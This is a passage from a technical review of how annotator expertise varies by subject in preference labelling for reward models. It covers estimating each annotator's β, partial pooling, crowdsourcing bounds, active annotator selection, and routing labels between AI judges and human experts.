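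Large differences in β take far fewer labels to detect. If a lawyer has β = 2 on law and 0.3 on code, 25 labels in each subject put the two estimates about 2.3 standard errors apart.

The number of pairs a project needs also depends on the size of the gap. For an annotator with β = 1, it needs nine times as many pairs with a gap of 0.3 as pairs with a gap of 1, because the closer pairs carry less information. Very easy pairs also carry little information, because nearly everyone gets them right. The most informative gap is about 2.4/β, where the annotator is right 92% of the time.

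In practice the gaps come from a reward model, whose errors bias the estimate of β, and more labels from the same annotator don't remove this bias. If all the legal gaps are 20% too large, the estimate of β for law will be 17% too small no matter how many legal questions the lawyer judges. Random errors in the gaps also pull the estimate towards zero, and when they are as large as the gaps themselves, the estimate is roughly half the true value.

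### What this means for PRISM

Liu and colleagues trained on about 33,800 PRISM comparisons, four fifths of their total, which is an average of 110 for each of the 308 values of β. If every β and every gap were 1, the standard error of each estimated β would be about 0.22. A 20% uncertainty about the scale of the gaps within a topic would raise it to 0.29.

An error of 0.22 may be tolerable for one cell, but it is a problem in a table of 308. Even if β were 1 in every cell, chance alone would probably push the highest estimate to about 1.6 and the lowest to about 0.4. These correspond to accuracies of 83% and 60%, so some annotators would look like experts and others like near-guessers even though expertise was the same in every cell.

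The 110 comparisons in a cell also provide less information than 110 independent comparisons would. A PRISM question has two to four answers, each with its own score, and four scores produce six comparisons. The 110 comparisons could therefore come from fewer than 20 questions, and comparisons that share a score also share its errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited data can make β noisy and suggest collecting extra labels for calibration.

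Without grouping annotators, the data shortage would be even worse. PRISM had about 1,500 participants, so fitting a separate β for each person and topic would leave about one comparison for estimating each β. Fitting a single β per person across all topics would use about 23 comparisons on average, which gives an error of 0.47. But if a group's members differ in skill, its β may describe none of them well.

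### Testing one person with gold items

A project can use gold items to measure an annotator's accuracy without a reward model, by counting how often the annotator is right. Telling 80% accuracy in one subject from 65% in another takes about 138 gold items in each, allowing a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing a real one. Telling 88% from 57% takes about 32 in each subject, and telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,100.

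Testing 40 annotators in ten subjects with 138 items each would take 55,200 judgements, more than the number of comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference. The project could reuse the same 1,380 items for everyone, so the main requirement is the annotators' time. Ten subjects also give 45 pairs to compare for each annotator, and about two of those pairs would seem to differ by chance alone.

### Partial pooling

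A better use of thin data is to estimate all the cells together and pull each one towards the average. The size of the pull depends on how much β truly varies between cells. If the true values have a standard deviation of τ and a cell's own estimate has a standard error of s, the cell should keep this share of its own estimate:

weight = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The rest comes from the average. For τ = 0.3, the weights are:

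| Labels in the cell | Standard error | Weight on the cell's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.26 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 15% |
| 57 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 110 | 0.22 | 66% |
| 400 | 0.11 | 88% |

If the average is 1, pooling would move the estimate for a cell with 110 labels from 1.6 to about 1.4. Pooling lowers the typical error in such cells from 0.22 to 0.17. Without pooling, the average would be a better estimate for a cell with fewer than 57 labels than one based on the cell's own data.

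A project can also estimate τ from the data. If 308 estimates have a standard deviation of 0.37, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.215, the estimate of τ is √(0.37² − 0.215²), or 0.30. This calculation uses every cell, so a project can learn fairly precisely how much expertise varies long before it knows which annotators are good in which contexts.

However, it does need an accurate estimate of how much of the spread is due to chance. If the 110 comparisons in each cell carry only as much information as 40 independent ones, chance accounts for 0.36 of the spread and τ falls to about 0.1. Treating overlapping comparisons as independent would therefore make context seem far more important than it is.

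Pooling underestimates specialists with few labels. A housing lawyer with β = 2, in a pool that averages 1, would get an estimate of about 1.15 after ten labels. Pulling each estimate towards the average of similar annotators helps. If annotators with law degrees average 1.8 on legal questions, the same ten labels would give the lawyer an estimate of about 1.83.

### Fewer numbers to estimate

Skill vectors and facts about annotators reduce the amount of data needed by sharing parameters between cells. For PRISM's 14 groups and 22 topics, a model with two skills has 72 parameters instead of 308, which raises the average number of comparisons per parameter from 110 to 470. The same model applied to 1,500 individuals has 3,044 parameters and an average of only 11 comparisons per parameter.

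A model based on five facts about each annotator, with separate effects in each topic, has 132 parameters whether there are 14 annotators or 1,500. That leaves about 256 comparisons per parameter. This model is probably the most practical choice for a project with many annotators who each label few comparisons.

The logistic form that Yan and colleagues use saves fewer parameters than it seems to. With 20 features, it would need 21 parameters per person, or 31,500 for 1,500 people, which is nearly as many as there are comparisons. Unless the weights are partially pooled across annotators, this form suits only a small team whose members each label thousands of items.

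These savings depend on the assumptions behind them. If two skills can't describe how people differ, the estimates settle precisely on the wrong values.

### How many answers specialised annotators must give

Crowdsourcing researchers have studied a related problem in which every question has two options and one right answer. They ask how many people must answer each question to keep the share of wrong final labels below a target ε.

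Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, work out how many answers each question needs when each annotator's accuracy p is the same on every question. They define the quality of a crowd as q, the average of (2p − 1)² across annotators. They prove that reaching an error rate of ε requires a number of answers per question proportional to (1/q) · log(1/ε), and that this number is sufficient up to a constant factor. They assume that questions are equally difficult, that mistakes are independent, and that annotators are right more than half the time on average.

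The formula also lets us estimate roughly how many more answers a model needs if it ignores context. Suppose half a crowd are lawyers and half programmers, each right 88% of the time in their own subject and 57% in the other. If we give each person a single accuracy for both subjects, everyone's is 72.5%, and q is 0.45², or 0.20. If we measure accuracy on legal questions separately, q is the average of 0.76² and 0.14², or 0.30. By this measure, the model that ignores subject needs about one and a half times as many answers.

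Kim, Lee and Chung (2021) analyse specialisation directly in *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing*. In their model, every annotator and every question has one of d hidden types, and the pair of types determines the probability of a right answer. In the simplest case, the types are equally common, and annotators are right with probability p on questions of their own type and with a lower probability on all others.

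If non-specialists still beat chance, the number of answers needed per question grows with log(1/ε) but not with the number of types, d. If they only guess, the best possible method needs on the order of d · log(1/ε) answers, while the guarantee for a majority vote needs d² · log(1/ε). With ten types, only one answer in ten then carries information. A method that can identify the informative answers can ignore the rest, so it needs ten times as many answers as it would from specialists alone. A majority vote also has to outweigh the noise from the guesses, which raises the number by another factor of ten.

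A calculation with specialists who are right 90% of the time shows the size of the effect. These are the answers per question needed to bring the error down to 5%:

| Number of types | Accuracy outside own type | Majority vote | Weighting people by known expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | about 65 | about 15 |
| 10 | 50% | about 420 | about 37 |
| 10 | 60% | about 37 | just under 25 |

Raising the outsiders' accuracy from 50% to 60% removes most of the advantage of knowing who the specialists are. Context is therefore most valuable in subjects where outsiders can barely tell good answers from bad, as with the GPQA questions, and may not be worth including for everyday requests.

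The last column assumes that we already know who is expert in what. To identify the experts, Kim and colleagues first have everyone answer a shared set of questions and group together people whose answers agree. Several people from each group then answer every remaining question. If the questions' types are unknown, the method treats the group that leans most strongly to one side as the specialists and gives the other groups less weight. When outsiders guess, the requirement under this procedure is on the order of d · log(d/ε), only slightly above the best possible.

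This works only if nobody is worse than chance in any subject, people of the same type agree with one another more than with other types, and specialists are the most accurate group in their own type. It also requires a great many questions. In one simulation, 60 annotators of four types all answered 200 shared questions, and 12 to 24 people answered each of the other 14,800. Most preference datasets have between one and five labels per pair.

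If the types are roughly known in advance, the method can instead measure how strongly each group leans across all the questions of a type. The number of answers needed then grows with 1/δ, compared with 1/δ² for a majority vote, where δ is the share of groups that beat chance in the hardest type. Preference feedback is closer to this case of known types, because anyone can read a prompt and assign it to a type such as law or code.

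Kim and colleagues also tested their methods with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The questions were about pictures of athletes from four sports and images from films of four genres. They report that the same person's accuracy varied widely between types of question, and that their methods recovered the right labels better than existing ones, most of which assume that workers rank in the same order of skill on every question. This is evidence that context can matter in practice, although the questions were factual and had right answers.

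### What carries over to preferences

The amount of preference data needed should still depend on the number of annotators and subjects in broadly the same way, and a shared set of questions should still help, but the exact numbers should differ. An annotator's accuracy varies even within a subject because some pairs of answers have larger reward gaps than others, and labels on nearly equal pairs provide little information about skill.

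The conditions about chance and agreement are a more serious problem. On the deposit question, tenants who all prefer the answer with the letter might agree with each other more than the lawyers do. A method that looks for the strongest shared preference would then treat the tenants as the specialists in tenancy law.

### One label per pair

Overlap helps to measure annotators but uses up labels that could have covered new pairs. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) measure annotators without overlap. They train a model on the raw labels and provisionally treat its predictions as correct. They then count how often each annotator disagrees with those predictions, and retrain the model with more weight on labels from annotators who disagree less. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

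They prove that this works for two-class classification if the total number of labels is large enough, on the order of m · log m for m annotators. The constants in the proof are very conservative, so the guarantee requires about 1.8 million labels for 40 annotators and 95% confidence. The growth rate is more informative than this total. If we treat each person in each of ten subjects as a separate annotator, the guarantee requires about 12 times as many labels.

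Khetan and colleagues also show that, for a fixed budget, labeling each item only once is best if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their experiments, this held at much lower accuracies too. In one simulation with 100 annotators and ten image classes, single labels gave the best model even though only a fifth of the annotators knew the answers and the rest guessed.

They also simulated annotators who knew some classes and guessed on others. The method still outperformed its rivals, but by a smaller margin, because it had to estimate more about each annotator. For a task with 1,000 classes, they restricted the simulated mistakes to groups of ten classes, since about 1,200 labels per annotator would have been too few to estimate a million possible confusions.

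The gain was modest with real annotators. On MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which people had marked the objects, a model trained on majority votes scored 0.433 on F1 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect). The new method scored 0.451, and a model trained on the final, corrected labels scored 0.512. Modelling the annotators therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between training on majority votes and training on corrected labels.

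The idea also applies to preferences, with the reward model replacing the classifier, but only if the reward model is right more often than the annotators it is used to check. It also gives little information about annotators on pairs where the reward model's prediction is uncertain. A sensible compromise is to collect one label for most pairs and spend a small share of the budget on having more than one annotator label some of the pairs in each subject.

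### One number per annotator or per label

When data are too thin for a table, a project can settle for less. *RE-PO* gives each annotator one reliability η, the probability that a label matches the error-free preference, and computes a confidence for each label. If the language model being trained gives the annotator's choice a probability of p, the confidence is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

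Training then treats the label as correct with weight w and as reversed with weight 1 − w. The new η is the average of w over the annotator's labels.

Suppose a lawyer is right 88% of the time on law and 73% overall, and the language model gives the lawyer's choice on a legal question a probability of 20%. With the overall accuracy, η = 0.73, w is 0.40 and training favors the response the lawyer rejected, whereas with the legal accuracy, η = 0.88, w is 0.65 and training favors the lawyer's choice. Using a specialist's average accuracy across subjects can therefore reverse the effect of their labels in their own field.

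*RE-PO* tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 identified people. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with reference answers, adjusting for length. Compared with ordinary DPO, the method raised the win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

It is not clear how much of this came from telling annotators apart. On data derived from UltraFeedback, where the method treated all labels as the work of one annotator, the gains over DPO were 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral. The weights on individual labels may therefore account for most of the improvement. Mistral's gain also depended on the settings. It scored 35.5% with the chosen starting reliability and update speed, but between 30.1% and 33.4% with the other settings tried, compared with 28.5% for DPO.

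*RE-PO* also proves that its estimates converge to the true reliabilities, but only if the language model's probabilities already match the true preferences. It warns that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* also makes training depend more on pairs where annotators agree. This approach needs several labels per pair, and a lone specialist's label would probably count for less. Both methods are reasonable defences against careless annotators.

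### Deciding whether to keep context

A team can compare models on labels held out of training. It should first fit one β for everyone, then one per annotator, and then one per annotator and subject with partial pooling. It should score each model by the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. Accuracy won't work because, with the same reward scores, every positive β predicts the same winner.

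For the lawyer and programmer with β values of 2 and 0.3, adding context lowers the average penalty from 0.586 to 0.524, and about 120 held-out labels are enough to distinguish the improvement from chance. If β varies between cells with a standard deviation of only 0.3, and each cell has 110 training labels, the improvement is about 0.006, and detecting it takes roughly 1,400 independent held-out labels. The project should hold out whole prompts, since comparisons that share an answer are not independent.

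A lower penalty means that context helps predict people's choices, but the reason may be a difference in taste or in the reward gaps rather than in expertise. Gold items can check for this if they include questions on which a popular answer is wrong. The project should keep the simpler model unless adding context improves predictions of held-out labels or gold items by more than chance would explain. It should rely on the gold items when using β as a measure of expertise.

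## Who should be asked about which question?

Once a project has estimated β for each annotator and subject, the obvious rule is to send every comparison to the annotator with the highest β for it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this rule in simulation. A program learned two control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk, from their four simulated annotators' comparisons of recorded attempts. These are the final rewards, with means and standard deviations over five runs:

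| Annotator asked | How the program picked pairs | Pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Both | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

"Disagreement" means choosing pairs on which several reward models make different predictions. "Similarity" means choosing two attempts that resemble each other, which avoids pairs that fall between the annotators' areas of expertise.

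Asking the annotator with the highest β clearly helped with walking, where the gain was nearly seven times its standard error. For the pole, the gain was only 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could explain much of it. Five runs are also too few to rank the three ways of picking pairs.

The program used the true β-functions, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge can't be known for real people. When the β-functions are estimated, the rule tends to pick someone whose estimate is too high by chance. If that person then gets every question, the project collects no more data on the others. Partial pooling and reserving some questions for other annotators both reduce this problem.

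The rule also doesn't account for workload. At a gap of 1, a lawyer whose β has fallen from 2 to 1 through fatigue is right 73% of the time, while a rested colleague with β = 1.5 is right 82% of the time.

### When a less reliable annotator is more informative

Even with perfect knowledge of β, the most reliable annotator is not always the best one to ask. The information that one label carries about the size of the gap is β²σ′(βΔ). For a given gap, this is greatest when βΔ is about 2.4:

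| True gap | Lawyer, β = 2 | Layperson, β = 0.3 | Most informative β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.022 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.022 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.016 | 0.6 |

At a gap of 4, the lawyer picks the worse answer about once in 3,000 comparisons, so a hundred of the lawyer's labels would look the same whether the gap was 4 or 8. A perfect judge's choices show only the order of the answers. The layperson picks the worse answer 23% of the time at a gap of 4 and 8% at a gap of 8, so these mistakes help to show how large the gap is.

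Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a method for selecting annotators in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*. Their program keeps a probability for every possible set of reward weights. For each new pair, it calculates how accurate those probabilities would be, on average, after an answer from each annotator. It then asks the annotator whose answer is expected to make them most accurate, and uses the answer to update them.

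The method was tested on 21 simulated annotators, whose known β values ranged from 0 to 4. It had to learn how much cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness matter in a restaurant. Over 100 repetitions of 100 questions each, it learned the weights more accurately than always selecting the most reliable annotator or selecting one at random. It selected reliable annotators early on, while it was still unclear which restaurants were better. Later it selected less reliable ones to learn how much better those restaurants were.

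However, the restaurants were unusually easy to tell apart. With Barnett and colleagues' ranges, the typical gap was about 30, so even an annotator with β = 1 almost never made a mistake. Preference comparisons are usually much harder. If Ouyang and colleagues' annotators were right 84% of the time, as their agreement rate suggests, βΔ was typically about 1.7. On such pairs, an annotator with up to twice their β would be at least as informative as they were.

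Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative when the reward has many features. They conclude that projects should not ask only lawyers about legal questions, because people from other areas can provide valuable insights. The theorem supports a narrower claim because it assumes that everyone shares one reward function. Under that assumption, a layperson's answers are useful because of how often the layperson makes mistakes, not because the layperson has a different point of view.

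Those mistakes are useful only if they are random. Suppose the true gap is 4 and the worse answer's length shifts everyone's log-odds by 0.8 in that answer's favour. The layperson's log-odds fall from 1.2 to 0.4, and dividing by β = 0.3 gives an estimated gap of 1.3. The lawyer's fall from 8 to 7.2, and dividing by β = 2 gives 3.6. Dividing by a small β magnifies any systematic error, so asking less reliable people is risky when they share a bias.

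The choice of annotator also depends on what the labels are for. If developers only need to know which answer is better, the lawyer is always the better choice. At a gap of 4, one label from the lawyer is right 99.97% of the time, compared with 77% for one from the layperson.

### Choosing the pair and the annotator together

Liu and colleagues also choose which pairs to ask about. The aim is to learn all the weights of a linear reward model as precisely as possible from a fixed number of labels. The algorithm works as follows:

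1. Collect a small first set of labels from varied prompts and annotators, and estimate the reward weights.
2. For every available pair and every annotator, calculate how much one more label would add to what the data show about the weights.
3. Ask the annotator in the best combination to judge that pair.
4. Re-estimate the weights with the new label, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

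The score in step 2 is

β²σ′(βd) · zᵀH⁻¹z

Here β is the annotator's value for the pair's subject, d is the current estimate of the gap, z lists the differences between the two answers' features, and H is a matrix that sums the information from all earlier labels. Choosing the highest score maximizes the determinant of H, which minimizes the size of the region of plausible weights. Statisticians call this D-optimal design.

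Suppose earlier labels have provided 100 units of information about the weight of accuracy and 4 about the weight of tone, with no interaction between them. One pair of responses differs by 1 in accuracy, and a lawyer with β = 2 could judge it. Another pair differs by 1 in tone, and the only available annotator has β = 0.3. If the reward gap is 1 in both pairs, the accuracy pair scores 0.42 × 1/100 = 0.0042 and the tone pair scores 0.022 × 1/4 = 0.0055. The algorithm chooses the less reliable annotator because so little is known about the weight of tone.

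Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of labels grows, this method does at least as well, measured by the determinant, as choosing only the pairs or only the annotators. They also give a cautious rule for choosing answers, which ranks them by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. The upper bound on how far this rule falls short of the best possible choices shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes about four times as many labels. Both results assume that the true β values are known and that the features are fixed.

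Their simulation had 20 annotators, five subjects and a budget of 1,000 labels. For PRISM, they used a budget of 5,000 and let the trained reward model choose one answer to each question. They then averaged the scores, out of 100, that participants had given to the chosen answers. To save time, the algorithm picked 50 or 100 combinations at once on PRISM:

| What the algorithm chose | Simulation, error in the weights | PRISM score, batches of 50 | PRISM score, batches of 100 |
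|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |

In the simulation, choosing the pairs helped more than choosing the annotators. On PRISM, choosing only the pairs did worse than random selection. Choosing both scored best, but beat random selection by only 1.0 and 0.5 points at the two batch sizes. Liu and colleagues report that these gains are statistically significant over 20 trials. However, random selection's score differed by almost 0.6 points between the two batch sizes, although batch size should have little effect on it, so the 0.5-point gain is weak evidence that choosing both helps.

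The budget of 5,000 also excludes the labels needed to estimate β. PRISM participants seem to have scored only their own conversations, so a conversation would rarely have a label from a different group. Some of the chosen annotators' labels may therefore have come from the fitted model rather than from people.

None of the experiments compares the method with always asking the most reliable annotator. In the simulation, the two would have performed similarly. The largest gap its formulas can produce is about 1.55, and even at that gap an annotator with β = 2 provides only 10% less information than the ideal one.

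Neither the main experiments nor those in the supplement compare giving each annotator a separate β for each subject with giving each a single β. They support active selection in general, but they don't show that context improved the selection. A direct test would run the same algorithm twice, once with separate βs for each subject and once with each annotator's β averaged over subjects.

The supplement's experiments on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback used three language models as annotators. The fitting procedure forced each model's β to average 2 across five groups of questions, so the algorithm could not learn that one model was a better judge overall.

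In a robustness test, the simulation chose pairs and annotators using wrong β values, and performance stayed stable. But the errors only raised β, by random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3, so the test did not cover underestimates of β, which are the likely error for a specialist with few labels.

### Paying for labels and knowing when to stop

Expert labels cost more, so a project should compare annotators by information per dollar. When the gap between two answers is 1, the lawyer's label carries 19 times as much information as the layperson's and is worth up to 19 times the price. For nearly equal answers, the ratio rises to 44. On everyday requests, where the two annotators may be equally reliable, the cheaper one is the better choice.

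Freedman and colleagues also consider when to ask at all. They define a hidden-utility bandit, a variant of the standard problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. At each step, a program either picks an option or asks an annotator to compare two items. Picking an option earns a reward, but the program observes only which item it got, not the item's value. Asking reveals a preference but incurs a fee and uses up a step that could have earned a reward.

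Active teacher selection keeps a probability for each possible set of rewards and for how often each option produces each item. Before every step, it simulates many possible futures and takes the action with the best average result. Unlike Barnett and colleagues' method, it plans more than one answer ahead. It can also stop requesting answers when more of them would be unlikely to change its actions.

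In one simulation, a program recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were more relevant. Active selection, in which the program chose when to ask and which professor to ask, earned more reward than methods that gathered feedback for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. It also did much better than a version that chose only when to ask and got a random professor.

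The professors' β values were 0, 0.01 and 50, so two of them were almost useless. The fixed-schedule methods estimated relevance from the professor with β = 0.01, who is right only 52% of the time even at a gap of 7, the largest in the paper's example. Part of the advantage over these methods may have come from asking a better professor rather than from better timing. Freedman and colleagues suggest that this noisy professor can sometimes be more informative than the accurate one, because the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the gap. But telling a gap of 3 from a gap of 1 in this way would take about 40,000 answers, and each run lasted only 1,000 steps.

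In the simulation that treated COVID-19 tests as annotators, the options were vaccines. Active selection identified the best vaccine with few tests. A program that gave vaccines at random and tested no one earned slightly more reward but never identified the best vaccine. Reward during the trial is too narrow a measure if that knowledge will be useful afterwards. The same applies to reward models, which developers keep using after the labelling ends.

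The paper's bounds on the number of questions needed are not a sound basis for a budget. Under its formula for the maximum, 14 questions would be enough to get 100 correct answers, with 95% confidence, from annotators who are right 88% of the time. The formula appears to count wrong answers instead of questions.

Freedman and colleagues give each annotator one β for all questions. Their planner could use a separate β for each annotator in each subject, but it would then have to track more possibilities, and it is already practical only for small problems. A simpler rule for language models is to stop buying labels in a subject when new ones no longer change which answers the reward model ranks first.

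### Letting specialists stay in their fields

A project may not need to find the best judge for each question. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies when a model trained on data from many specialists can outperform every one of them. It proves that, with two experts, this requires the better expert on a question to also tend to be the more likely source of its training data, when questions are weighted by how much the experts differ in skill.

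For example, the lawyer and the programmer were each right 88% of the time in their own field, 57% in the other's and 73% overall. If each supplies 80% of the labels in their own field, 82% of the pooled labels are right. That falls to 73% if each supplies half the labels in both fields, and to 63% if each supplies only 20% of the labels in their own field.

Abreu and colleagues tested the idea with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs of facts about an invented world. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on a million of these paragraphs. When there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew, the model answered almost every question correctly. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other subjects.

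A larger model could also combine facts when no single expert knew all of them, but less reliably. It answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. Pooling feedback from French speakers and lawyers may therefore be a poor substitute for asking a lawyer who speaks French.

These experiments involved imitating text, not learning from preference labels, but they suggest that letting annotators skip questions outside their field could be an easier alternative to estimating β. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines already allowed this for coding. It works only if annotators recognise the limits of their knowledge, and a tenant who has never heard of the 14-day rule may see no reason to skip the deposit question.

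### A person or an AI judge

Projects can also send comparisons to a language model acting as judge. Suppose the AI judge is right 95% of the time on one kind of question and 55% on another, while the available lawyer is right 88% of the time on both. Sending the first kind to the lawyer instead lowers accuracy by 7 points, and sending the second raises it by 33. A layperson who is right 57% of the time on the second kind would raise it by only 2. The project therefore has to decide both whether to ask a person and which person to ask.

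*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a labelling system for online retail that estimates whether a language model can label an item directly, needs to reason first, or is likely to fail either way. The system sends items of the last kind to human reviewers, within a fixed budget. Their labels can serve as training data and help improve the written rules. The system treats human review as the truth, although *The Differential Reasoning Router* acknowledges that reviewers can disagree, especially about subjective rules. In preference feedback, that assumption would hide the differences between annotators.

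*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing which comparisons between language models to pay people to label. It gives each comparison a probability of being sent to a person, which is lower for expensive comparisons but never below a set minimum. Calculating these probabilities requires an estimate of how people would choose, which can come from past labels or an AI judge.

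That minimum would also help in preference projects. If people saw only the cases where an AI judge's confidence was low, nobody would discover its confident mistakes. For example, a judge that confidently applied the wrong deadline of 30 days for landlords to return a deposit would never send the tenant's question to a lawyer. Sending even 2% of confident cases to specialists would give 200 checks for every 10,000 such cases.

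### Whose values the routing leaves out

Choosing annotators by expertise could reduce the influence of people whose preferences differ. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background. If the estimates are biased, the system will ask some groups too rarely and exclude their perspectives. Costs can have a similar effect if expert annotators are expensive because they belong to privileged groups.

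This is a serious risk because the error can sustain itself. For example, the careful annotators who valued friendliness over accuracy got an estimated β of only 0.16. A routing system would then stop asking them, so it would get no new labels showing that they have a consistent standard of their own. With random assignment, they would at least keep providing that evidence.

Freedman and colleagues propose auditing the estimates for demographic bias and setting fairness constraints on who gets questions. Even with these constraints, a group's answers may have little effect on the reward model. If the model keeps β at 0.16 for a group, a label from that group moves two equal scores apart only about one twelfth as far as a label from someone with β = 2. An audit should therefore also test whether the group needs its own reward weights. Gold items on plain facts would help too, because a group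 that does well on them probably disagrees elsewhere for reasons other than ignorance.

Abandoning routing could also cause harm. If lay annotators outvote the lawyer on the deposit question, the language model learns to give every tenant the wrong deadline, including tenants from the groups that routing might exclude.

A better solution is to separate the factual question from the question of value. A lawyer can check whether the landlord had 14 or 30 days. A varied group of tenants, told the correct deadline, can then say which answer they would prefer. This takes at least two judgements per pair, so it makes most sense where factual mistakes have serious consequences and people want different things from an answer. On questions of pure taste, a project has little reason to choose annotators by expertise and should choose ones who represent the people who will use the system.
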